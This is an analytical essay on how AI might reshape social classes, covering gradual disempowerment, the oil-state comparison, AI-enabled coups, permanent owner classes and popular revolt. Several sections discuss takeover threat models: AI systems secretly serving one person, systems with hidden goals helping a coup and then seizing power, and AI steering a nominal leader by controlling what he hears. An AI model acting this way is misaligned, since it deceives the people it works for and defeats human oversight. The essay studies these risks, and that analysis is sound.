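People might also go on hiring one another. The economist Alex Imas, quoted in the borretti.me essay, expects jobs to move into a "relational sector" of nurses, teachers, therapists, performers and personal chefs, where customers want a human being. If he is right, wages, employers and a working class would survive. The essay accepts this forecast for the sake of argument but argues that such workers would have no leverage, for the same reason as the podcasters. Rulers could then withdraw the old concessions, but class relations would remain recognisable, which is a smaller change than the full argument predicts.

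### Societies that run on people

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar forecast without assuming that an elite decides to abandon anyone. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not run without people.

Their example for the economy is a cup of coffee, which a customer can buy because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it and the customer has earned money by doing something else. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. If AI did the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers. Workers would then have less to spend, so firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

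Culture has depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that destroyed its followers also lost the people who passed it on. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on most ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading after it has ruined the communities that adopted it.

No one has to plan these changes. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide, and a state that keeps human administrators falls behind its rivals. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people avoid poverty but depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

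Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people may be richer than today. They still vote, and politicians still pass laws, but AI systems advise the politicians and draft and explain the laws. Political offices remain, but the old class relations end because few people still work for wages. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks wealthy.

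The theory's weak point is that it can have little direct evidence. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the effect of relying on human labour is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't rely on it.

### The comparison with oil states

Oil-rich states come closest, because their rulers can raise money without taxing their people. Oil production is concentrated in a few places, so governments can easily capture the revenue. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the political result as "no taxation, no representation". Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their "intelligence curse" on this comparison.

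Oil wealth does not always have the same effect. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had one autocrat for decades, and both later earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that such differences arose because autocrats who feared a revolt built welfare states. Like Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote, this suggests that fear of revolt can lead rulers to make concessions even when they don't need people's labour.

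Political scientists have argued for years about whether oil favours autocracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), objected that earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another, and that these countries may be autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. They instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for dependence on oil and minerals to undermine democracy.

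Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The big oil change* (2014) that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but that a pronounced curse has existed since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and began to receive the money themselves. This timing fits the dependence argument, because oil can free rulers from depending on taxpayers only if the rulers receive the income. Lall (2017) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's work, filling gaps in the data with several sets of plausible values, and his results supported Andersen and Ross.

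Evidence from countries whose oil is running out supports the same conclusion. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 producers whose output had declined for at least ten years. Ten years after peak production, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. On balance, the evidence favours a link between resource income and autocracy since about 1980, though the effect is moderate.

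The link also seems to work mainly by keeping autocrats in power, with less sign that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it remained one. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that two of its examples, Norway and Congo, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair for any pair of countries, but it has less force against studies that follow many countries over time.

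This research doesn't test the claim about classes, because it measures how democratic governments are, and because even the most oil-dependent ruler still needs people to work in the oil fields, ministries and security forces. An AI economy might need none of them, and AI would not run out as oil does, so Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger. They could well be right, but no oil state has gone through anything close to the change they forecast.

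### Reasons the old order might last

Machine rulers might keep elections and welfare so that people would accept their rule. Kulveit and colleagues note that states rely on willing compliance for basic tasks such as keeping order and collecting taxes, since constant force is expensive. Weak or newly installed machine rulers would therefore have a good reason to seek legitimacy. But rulers who collect no taxes from people and have cheap robotic police would gain little from consent. Some human rulers want admiration for its own sake, and nobody knows whether AI systems would.

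*How to Count AIs (2026)*, a legal paper on liability for AI agents, replies to the theory of gradual disempowerment. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and can use that power to protect themselves. This is a serious answer while elected governments control the police and the courts, but once AI systems hold the actual power, voting can change only what those systems allow.

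Institutions also have inertia, which borretti.me ranks as the most likely reason that powerful AI might not disempower people. The essay gives the example of retired people, who do no paid work but, it argues, have at least as much power as any other group in the West, because workers and soldiers would rather avoid disorder. The example shows that people can keep their political rights for decades after they stop working, but it is less reassuring about a society in which nobody works, since today's pensioners have relatives in jobs and everyone else expects to grow old. Drago and Laine also worry about what inertia would preserve, warning in *The Intelligence Curse* that today's power structures might become permanent, with no way left for anyone to rise. The old hierarchy would then remain after most of the work and bargaining that supported it had gone.

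The most hopeful objection is that machine rulers might value people for their own sake. Carvalho doubts that moral commitment would restrain a human elite for long, because rich families living apart from everyone else would gradually stop identifying with them. His reasoning doesn't apply to AI systems, because any concern they had for people might come from training and not depend on living among them. Providing well for people might also take only a trivial share of output, as in the illustration where output reached 10,000.

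A kind AI ruler would not necessarily preserve the structure of society, though. In a scenario on borretti.me, a benevolent superintelligence takes over and looks after everyone, but people have no control over the future and become "something like pets". They might live very well without employers, taxes or any government of their own. A kind ruler could instead keep jobs and parliaments going because people were attached to them. If machines do not need people, the structure of society depends mainly on what the machines want, which cannot be predicted from the dependence argument.

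### How much rulers still need people in 2026

The claim that AI can supply the labour, the revenue and the soldiers does not yet hold. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey from September 2026, starts from an economy in which the effects of AI are still modest. According to borretti.me, every advanced economy is in effect at full employment after two centuries of automation. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Firms also still need employees for much of what they do with AI. Carvalho cites studies in which AI raised the productivity of people in customer support, medical diagnosis and software development.

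Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those of oil, rulers would have begun to depend less on workers for revenue. The 2022 figure predates the newest AI systems, so it can serve as a baseline for measuring the change.

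Current employment is weaker evidence about the future. The September survey reports that the computing power used for leading AI models doubles every six months, and it cites researchers who classify today's models as AGI. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* distinguishes the tasks AI could perform from those firms have handed over to it, and in its model, adoption lags behind capability. Modest effects on employment could therefore mean that AI cannot yet do most jobs, or that firms have been slow to reorganise. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. If automation follows that path, good wages and full employment would give people little warning of the collapse.

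AI systems that seized power in 2026 would still need people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. A strike would therefore hurt them, which would give them a practical reason to keep paying wages and running schools.

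## The view that a human elite would stay on top

AI might leave a very small number of people in charge. Writers who expect this give two different answers to Carvalho's question of who controls those who control AI. Some expect a small group to seize the state using AI systems that obey the group. Others expect no seizure, but think that whoever owns the machines when human labour loses its value will stay rich and powerful permanently. Either outcome could change the structure of society, though neither is strictly an AI takeover.

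### Seizing power with few accomplices

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, and they needed other people's cooperation to do it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, examines how AI might change this. Like Kulveit and colleagues, it starts from the premise that even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to help.

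Advanced AI could free a ruler from depending on human supporters. Developers could in principle train a whole AI workforce to follow one person's orders, so that person would not have to win and keep the allegiance of officers. Forethought adds that AI systems might secretly serve one person while appearing to serve the public, and that a few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves. A small group could then take power without first persuading many others, even in an established democracy.

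The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and public administration, and on robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 Forethought judged that these capabilities were far beyond what existed but could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production might bring the cost below $1.

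A ruler who took power this way would also depend less on his supporters afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that AI that followed his commands could do the work of the people who now help a dictator administer the state and prevent uprisings. Forethought thinks the ruler could eventually replace even his closest allies, and that AI systems could go on pursuing his goals indefinitely. Potential accomplices therefore have a selfish reason to refuse, because helping him would make them dispensable, though each may still hope to be the exception.

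Nobody can reliably estimate the danger. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives its team members' guesses of the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become, in effect, dictator of the world, assuming that AI itself does not take over. The guesses range from 2 to 20 per cent, and would be higher if they included small groups. Such a wide range among colleagues suggests that they have little evidence.

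Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure for them to follow the law. Anthropic has tried to train its model, Claude, not to help people seize power illegitimately. In a January 2026 document on how Claude should behave, it notes that people who seized power this way have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate. To preserve that check, it asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

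If every powerful system behaved like this, a would-be dictator might find machines as hard to enlist as human soldiers. But the refusal depends on training, and Forethought considers the heads of AI projects, who have great influence over training, to be among the people most likely to stage a coup. A government at war might also accept systems with looser rules to get them sooner.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, predicting that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. AI agents can operate across borders, and no court can imprison them. They also lack the emotions that make people fear punishment, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in human terms. The point about punishment is a good one, since a ruler can threaten a disloyal colonel but not software. It matters less if the software has no ambitions of its own. The ruler would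 then have to fear faulty training or an intruder who changed the system's instructions, which purging the officer corps would not prevent.

### Officials and professionals without a function

Forethought writes about how people might seize power and says little about social classes, but its argument has implications for them. A general who takes a capital today needs majors to hold the ministries, inspectors to collect taxes, judges to settle disputes and editors to defend him in print. He gives them salaries and rank, and they make up much of the upper class under his rule. The elite theorists assumed that a ruler governs through such a minority, but he would no longer need one if AI filled all these posts.

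The offices might survive in name, and the ruler could even use their powers more fully, since governments often lack the staff to exercise all their legal powers. But the people who used to hold the offices would no longer have leverage over him. Careers in the army, the courts and the civil service, which have long allowed families to rise or keep their place, would close. If one human seized power, society could therefore change more than it has in many revolutions, because revolutionaries who dismissed the old officials still had to appoint new ones.

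A ruler might keep human officials anyway. He may want people who can tell him whether the machines' reports are true, or he may enjoy having a court. The officials would then be courtiers, whose incomes would depend on his favour and no longer on work he needed.

Professionals threatened by AI would be better placed to resist than most workers whom machines have displaced. Horses had no power to resist, and their number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines took over their work. Industrial workers did better because they had votes and unions. Even so, the real wages of American men without college degrees have stagnated since the late 1970s, and several economists blame this more on workers' loss of bargaining power than on technology or trade.

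Lawyers, officials and other graduates have skills and connections that help them organise, and popular anger seldom brings down a government without leadership. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro had all trained as lawyers. Some scholars of revolution use the term "counter-elites" for ambitious, educated people who find no suitable place in the existing order and turn against it. These scholars count a surplus of such people among the main causes of upheavals from the European revolutions of 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011.

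The United States already had a surplus of lawyers before AI could do much legal work. It had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Around 2020, about a quarter of the starting salaries law graduates reported were close to $190,000 and about half were close to $60,000, with very few in between. Many graduates in the lower group had borrowed heavily to pay for law school. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work.

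That figure describes tasks, so we can't infer from it how many lawyers will lose their jobs, and many disappointed graduates take worse jobs rather than become revolutionaries. But the order in which AI replaces people could matter a lot to a would-be ruler. If professionals lose their positions while the army and police are still human, he will face capable opponents who may find sympathisers among them. If AI replaces the soldiers first, the professionals' ability to organise will threaten him much less.

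### A permanent class of owners

In one forecast, the owners of capital become a permanent upper class without a coup, because everyone else has nothing left to sell. The law stays in force and nobody's property is confiscated. Drago and Laine fear that today's power structures might become permanent, partly for this reason. The forecast contradicts a belief, common among people who follow AI, that money will stop mattering once machines can do everything.

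Capital in this argument means factories, data centres and software, as well as the money that buys them. It is surprisingly hard at present to buy results, because they often depend on talented people. A rich buyer may not recognise talent, talent is very scarce, and the most gifted people may care more about their own projects than about pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX, and it had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still far surpassed it.

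AI could remove this obstacle. Once a single system is an outstanding engineer, anyone who can afford the computers can run a thousand copies of it, and the copies will do dull work as readily as interesting work. Owners could then spend their money directly on whatever they wanted done.

The same change would close the routes by which people without money have risen. An investor who can start hundreds of companies run entirely by AI does not need a clever founder with no savings. Scientists would compete with systems that learn faster than they do. Politics might stay open longer, since voters may insist on human candidates and politicians decide what the rules allow.

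None of this has to make anyone poor. A government could pay everyone a generous income, and private charity could also help a great deal if the economy grew enough. Suppose that American billionaires gave away 1 per cent of their wealth. For that gift to provide every person on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000, their wealth would first have to grow about 70,000-fold, or roughly 16 doublings. If it doubled every three months, this would take four years.

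People who make the argument worry that society would stop changing. A child's rank would depend on what their parents or grandparents owned when labour lost its value, much as a feudal family might owe its position to an ancestor who had fought in the right battle. Having an uncle who had worked at a leading AI company would matter more than anything the child could achieve. In the best case, such a society might be a richer but more unequal version of Norway, where everyone lives well on wealth that hardly anyone works to produce. In a worse case, it would have a hereditary aristocracy that nobody could challenge. Countries could become ranked in the same way, and people born in poorer ones would find it harder to move to rich ones, which would no longer need immigrant workers.

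Governments could prevent this by redistributing property as well as income, but history is not encouraging. In *The Great Leveler*, the historian Walter Scheidel traces past large reductions in inequality to mass warfare, violent revolution, the collapse of states, and epidemics. Peaceful reform played a much smaller part.

This future would be the reverse of elite replacement. The same families would stay on top and courts would still protect their property, but the families' income would no longer come from other people's work.

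### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Landowning aristocrats once held a position much like that of the capital owners in this forecast. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned most of the capital in nearly every society, mainly as land, and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, violently in some countries and peacefully in others, even though canals, railways and factories required enormous investment, which should have favored people who were already wealthy.

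This history casts doubt on whether humanity as a whole could live off an economy run by machines. People would be like the aristocrats, and AI systems that traded and saved for themselves would be like the industrialists. The comparison also applies to a small human elite, since a group that owns capital today may not own the capital created later.

The aristocracy declined partly because the most profitable form of capital changed. Farmland brought in a steady return that could not grow much. A successful factory could earn enough to pay for another, so industrialists who had started with a small loan could overtake families that had owned land for centuries. Wealth held in AI systems and the computers they run on might outgrow wealth held in today's houses and company shares in the same way.

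Investing a little in everything might not protect owners, because most of the growth in a period of upheaval comes from new firms, and outsiders often can't invest in them. An ordinary index fund holds shares in large, established companies and misses nearly all start-ups. Some of the fastest-growing firms need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

Owners also cannot capture all the value that others produce with their property. A landlord who knew how much wheat a field would yield could set the rent so high that the tenant kept almost nothing. He couldn't do this to somebody who wanted to build a mill, because he didn't know how much it would earn. The mill owner kept what the mill earned beyond the rent and invested it. AI systems that were allowed to keep money could likewise save whatever earnings people failed to collect from them.

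An invented example shows how much such a leak would matter. Suppose that people own the whole economy and that it doubles ten times. In each doubling, independent AI systems take 1 per cent of the new wealth that would otherwise have gone to people. At the end, people still own about 95 per cent of the economy. If the AI systems take half of that new wealth instead, people end up with less than 6 per cent. But the economy would be about a thousand times larger, so people's share would be worth nearly 60 times as much as everything they owned at the start.

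A small leak therefore poses little threat to owners unless growth continues for a very long time, but a large one can take away their control of the economy even as they become far richer. The speed of growth also matters, because ten doublings would take more than 230 years at 3 per cent a year but only ten years if AI made the economy double annually.

People might lose control of companies even while they still owned them. Shareholders already know little about what happens inside most firms and leave decisions to managers who know more. If AI systems ran a company faster than any person could follow, its shareholders might still receive dividends and vote at annual meetings without influencing anything important.

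### Rich heirs and obedient machines

The obvious objection is that many heirs of the European nobility are still very rich. But people usually have in mind the families that did best. England and Scotland had only 322 peers in 1707, whereas Europe had perhaps 3 or 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, about 2 per cent of its population. A fair test would have to include the families that lost their titles and land as well as the British dukes who kept theirs.

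Even if the test showed that most noble families had stayed rich, it would not show that they had stayed powerful. An earl's descendant today may have a large house and much better medical care than the earl had, but hardly more say in government than the neighbours. Many aristocrats invested in industry and gained from the change that ended their class's dominance. As individuals, they had little reason to give up a profit to defend their class. The owners of capital in an AI economy might do the same, and their descendants could be comfortable for centuries without holding power.

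A more serious objection is that AI systems, unlike industrialists, may have no interests of their own. Aristocrats lost ground because managers, inventors and factory owners worked for themselves. If developers learned to build AI that served its owner completely, an owner with a tenth of the capital would in effect also have a tenth of the economy's talent, all of it working to make that owner richer. No independent machine would have better information than the owner's machines, so the owner would lose very little value to others.

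Completely obedient AI would answer the worry about machines, but nobody has yet shown that developers can build it. One human owner could still outcompete another, so particular families could fall. Complete obedience would also endanger owners, because it would let a ruler govern without other people's help, and such a ruler might not want to share the country with a class of rich shareholders.

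### Owners who depend on the state

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, another essay on borretti.me, makes this danger its main argument against the idea of a permanent upper class. It pictures the future economy as a pyramid. At the base, machines do all the work. At the top, the state has a monopoly on violence, enforces property rights and can change them. A very thin layer of shareholders sits in between. Unlike the old aristocracy, which provided the army with officers, these shareholders would have no part in production, war or administration.

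The essay describes a hypothetical war in which the state wants a company's factories and the owners object. They go to court, but they have no army, and their wealth consists of legal claims that only the state can enforce. The state arrests them and takes their shares. The next day, the AI system that runs an arms manufacturer has a board of generals and members of Congress, and it keeps making missiles.

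States today have a practical reason not to confiscate property: it frightens the people who invest, invent and manage, so a country that does it usually becomes poorer. According to *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, that reason would disappear once the work was done by machines that worked equally well for any owner. The essay also allows that people and AI working together might be more productive than AI alone. In that case confiscation would still do economic damage, and owners who contributed something would be safer.

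The argument depends on the claim that rich people have little political power of their own, which the essay recognises as the main point of disagreement. The claim is doubtful in the short run, because politicians and generals often own shares themselves, and Gilens and Page found that economic elites had substantial influence on American policy. A law-abiding AI system might also refuse to help with an illegal confiscation, though it would not have that objection if a parliament changed the law first.

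The essay and Forethought also disagree about whether owners could acquire force. The essay assumes that a state would never let companies have autonomous weapons. Forethought thinks that the head of an AI company might gain control of military systems without the government's knowledge, and would then control the state instead of depending on it. Ordinary investors would do badly in either case. Someone who controls the AI systems a government relies on may be able to bargain with it or even replace it, but someone who merely owns shares in the company can do neither. If a human upper class did become permanent, it would probably be much smaller than the group of people who own capital today.

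### Machines that rule through people

Even rulers who control both the state and the machines might not keep their power. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that competition between states would gradually push them aside. People need sleep, and they know only a fraction of what an advanced AI knows. In a war, a state whose AI could organise a counter-attack while its leaders slept would have an advantage over one that waited for them to wake. States that left more decisions to AI would tend to win, and the people nominally in charge would eventually become a "ceremonial, vestigial organ".

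Under such an arrangement, a president might receive a report every morning with three options. An AI system wrote the report, selected the options, and can predict which one the president will choose. The president signs the order and believes the decision was his.

Leaders would face less pressure to hand over decisions if their state had no serious rivals, because they could decide slowly without much risk. The pressure would also be weaker if rival states agreed to keep people in control and could check that the others complied. The essay assumes that conflict between states will be severe enough to make such restraint too dangerous.

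AI systems might also choose a human ruler deliberately. Forethought considers a case in which the systems that helped with a coup were secretly pursuing goals of their own. The coup might succeed for a time, and then the AI systems would take power for themselves. In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, one participant suggested that AI systems could "divide and rule", gaining influence by offering greedy people chances to increase their power. The participant believed the Spanish conquistadors had done much the same.

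Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued more reassuringly in the same discussion that if AI systems seized a country for somebody and then handed over power as instructed, this would be evidence that they really did obey people. Another participant objected that systems which had found it convenient to use people during the coup might go on using them until they had accumulated more power. Finnveden accepted that this was possible and pointed out that it could then be unclear whether to call the result a human takeover or an AI takeover. For example, AI systems might keep a human leader for the moment because he is useful in international politics. He would believe he was in charge, even though the AI systems were almost certain to end up in control.

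If an AI takeover means that AI systems have decisive power, it has already happened in this case, whatever the leader believes. It could be very hard to recognise. The clearest test would be to see who prevailed when the leader and the AI systems disagreed, but systems that controlled what he read and heard might prevent any disagreement from arising. Foreign governments would have even less evidence.

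While the leader was useful, the AI systems would have good reason to leave most institutions alone. A president can deal convincingly with other countries only if he appears to have a working government behind him, so the cabinet would still meet and ambassadors would still be posted abroad. Most citizens might see less change in society than after an ordinary election. Officials would keep their jobs only until the AI systems could manage without the leader.

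## The view that society would be remade before any takeover

AI may take years or decades to gain decisive power, and people will respond to it during that time. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that their response could set off revolt, political conflict or strict new controls before any machine is able to rule. He doesn't ask whether a takeover would preserve the social structure, but his argument makes it uncertain which structure the machines would take over, whereas forecasts of machine rule usually start from society as it is today.

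### People as onlookers

Jedlička criticises scenarios in which people lose control little by little, and examines two closely. One is the theory of gradual disempowerment. In the other, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how manipulation, surveillance, security threats, economic disruption and the loss of rights might each do limited harm until together they make society collapse.

Both scenarios include only feedback that makes the danger worse. For example, a firm that replaces its staff with AI can undercut its rivals, so the rivals replace their staff too. But layoffs could also start feedback in the other direction, if the dismissed workers organise, a party takes up their cause and parliament makes automation more expensive. Jedlička thinks leaving out such responses reduces people to "relatively static onlookers". He blames technological determinism, the belief that technology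 develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They mention revolution as a last resort, but expect a state with advanced AI to stop unrest before it has any effect. They disagree with Jedlička mainly about whether resistance would work, which depends on when it happens.

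### How a gradual change could become a conflict

Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could redirect the spread of AI. The first is interpretation. People act on what they believe about a situation, and their actions can make the belief come true, as when customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He suggests that whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whom the public blames. AI invites strong interpretations because so much public debate presents it as either saving humanity or ending it.

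Beliefs become politically important when people organise around them. Workers' movements drew a shared account of their situation from Marx's analysis of class conflict, and their opponents organised against it. Jedlička imagines a similar division over AI. The "AI-loyalists" would be AI entrepreneurs and the employees of AI companies and of the firms that supply and serve them. They would have money, political influence and a common interest in the industry's growth. The "anti-AI radicals" would be people who had lost jobs or control over their lives. He expects the radicals to form a bloc only if governments fail to help such people through redistribution, protected jobs or other measures.

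His precedents are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. They are good evidence that people resist machines that threaten their living, but not that resistance stops the machines.

Early decisions can also be hard to reverse, which social scientists call path dependence. Britain settled a contest between rival railway gauges with an 1846 Act of Parliament. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped a single gauge replace more than twenty. Jedlička thinks decisions about AI, such as whether companies publish their models and what rules they train into them, could last in the same way. A fairly small political conflict could then have large effects if it came while these decisions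 were still open.

The outcome may also differ between countries. The European Union's labour protections and welfare systems might prevent the unrest that job losses would cause elsewhere, while China's Communist Party can control how AI is used and much of what people hear about it. Jedlička therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose power in the same way. AI might take over a welfare state in one region and a country recovering from civil conflict in another.

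Jedlička's last mechanism concerns private life. He suggests that people who grow attached to AI may defend it politically, while others may feel that it restricts them and rebel. Psychologists call the second response reactance, an urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. In a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues, children bonded within days with robots that were designed to give warmth and touch but could not talk, and sought comfort from them while separated from their mothers. This is still his most speculative mechanism. He acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence yet that AI replaces human relationships in the long term, and children's affection for robots is weak evidence of how adults would vote.

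### The social singularity

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold such as the arrival of AGI or a runaway increase in machine intelligence. They usually expect society to change when AI crosses that threshold or soon afterwards. Jedlička argues that society could change first. He defines a "social singularity" as a break in how society develops that people bring about because they expect the technological singularity. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest doesn't qualify.

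If a prediction of superintelligence frightened enough people, they could then keep it from coming true. But Jedlička allows that people may ignore the warnings and the technology may arrive anyway, or that a government may crush a revolt and come out stronger, which could delay change for decades. He also doesn't rule out an attempted AI takeover in the meantime. In a footnote, he adds that a very advanced AI might foresee social upheavals or even cause them.

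He doesn't try to predict when a social singularity might happen, since revolutions often surprise even the people who take part. One reason he cites is the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds. A crowd of a hundred people might include one who will riot even if nobody else does, a second who will join once one person is rioting, a third who will join once two are, and so on. All hundred end up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first person riots. Someone surveying the opinions of the two crowds could hardly tell them apart.

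The weakness of Jedlička's theory is that it is compatible with almost any future, including one in which nothing much happens for a long time. He acknowledges that it isn't a complete predictive model and that others still need to work out when each mechanism becomes decisive. The theory gives good reason to distrust forecasts that describe only one path, but it is very little help in choosing between paths.

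### Which society the machines would take over

If Jedlička is right about the conflict, it becomes harder to compare society before and after a takeover. In an invented example, AI causes mass layoffs in a country in the early 2030s. Violent strikes follow, and in 2035 a government backed by the AI industry suspends elections, nationalises the data centres and puts the unemployed on a state allowance. In 2040 the AI systems that run the ministries stop obeying the government.

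Comparing 2039 with 2041 is the right way to measure the effect of the takeover. The same ministries would be paying the same allowance under new rulers, so on this measure the takeover is a case of elite replacement. A historian who compared 2026 with 2041 would find that elections, most wages and the old owners had gone, and might conclude that the takeover had transformed the social structure. But that comparison measures everything AI did to the country, including the changes that came before the takeover.

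Conflict could also change which institutions the machines were able to keep. After a civil war, there might be no working administration or army left, as in the collapsed states that Skocpol studied, and the machines would have to build their own or do without.

### Whether the time for revolt is limited

The main argument against Jedlička is that revolt works only while rulers need people or cannot police them cheaply. Crowds defeat armed governments because soldiers can't shoot everyone, and once some soldiers think the government will fall, they change sides to keep a place under the next one. Their desertion makes the fall more likely. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a dictator might use drones and robots instead of soldiers. These have no careers to protect, and a factory can replace the ones a crowd destroys. If AI also does the work, a strike would not hurt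 the ruler.

On this argument, even a successful revolt might not help people for long, because they could not revolt again if a later government took back what they had won. The victory would last only if it produced changes that later rulers could not undo or did not want to undo.

The time could begin to run out well before robots patrol the streets. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a review of research on authoritarian rule, such governments often manipulate information because it costs less than open repression, and they harass and threaten people early to deter wider opposition. In the crowd of a hundred, police who could identify the second person and keep her at home would not need to act against the other ninety-nine.

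A few engineers with secret access to the automated forces could perhaps still bring down a ruler after crowds had lost the power to do so. But that would be closer to a coup than a revolution, and most people would have no part in it.

The two arguments hold at different times. While employers need workers and the police are human, as in 2026, Jedlička's mechanisms can work. If AI replaces the workers first, strikes would lose their force, but rulers would still have to fear a crowd that the police won't shoot. If it replaces the police first, workers could still shut down the power stations, but organising them would be dangerous. The time for popular revolt would be over only after both changes, and countries might reach that point decades apart.

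This is a problem for Jedlička, who thinks that people might lose power gradually for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. Unrest that late would be the most likely to fail. The opposing argument also has a problem, because it depends on people waiting. Anyone who believes that the time for revolt is limited has a reason to act early, and acting on an expectation is what Jedlička describes. Rulers who believe that time is limited have a reason to make promises and delay.

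### Strikes and bargaining over AI

Some resistance in 2025 and 2026 aimed to stop advanced AI altogether. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, but acknowledges that current protests are too small to halt the technology.

Unions had more success with smaller demands. In October 2026 city workers in Oakland, California, voted by 94.1 per cent to authorise a strike over AI, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία* (2026). The city then agreed that for three years it would retrain or move staff whose jobs were at risk from automation instead of dismissing them, and the union postponed the strike. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026) reports that health-care unions at Kaiser Permanente won a say in decisions about AI. Television animation performers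 approved a contract with stronger AI protections, as reported in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (2026), but their union's president, Sean Astin, warned that no agreement could make studios produce more.

Other disputes were still open. In November, 94 per cent of 300 American staff at Reuters voted on whether to authorise a strike, and 96 per cent of those voters approved it (Gruenberg, 2026, *Nationwide, Reuters journalists authorize strike*). The main issues were AI protections and wages. The strike would be the first open-ended stoppage at Reuters since 1980 (Culpepper, 2026, *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*). At Yale, clerical and technical workers held their largest rally since 1983 after 14 months of negotiations. They accused the university of introducing a $150 million AI tool without the required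 90 days' notice (Connecticut Public, 2026, *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI*).

The successful agreements protected particular groups of workers but did not change class relations. They also did little to slow AI's spread. newmoney cites a 2026 survey in which nearly seven in ten American state and local agencies had adopted generative AI tools or were doing so. The agreements are also temporary. The animation contract ends in June 2030, and if AI can do much more of the work by then, the performers will have less bargaining power.

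Staff at AI companies have a different kind of leverage, because the companies need them to build the technology. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, after what NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) called massive pushback from employees. He had already given the group the same amount, and it still spent at least $54 million on the elections. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) found that researchers had rarely studied what such employees could achieve together. Their leverage may not last long, since AI systems already do a growing share of the companies' work.

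### Voters, legislators and AI companies

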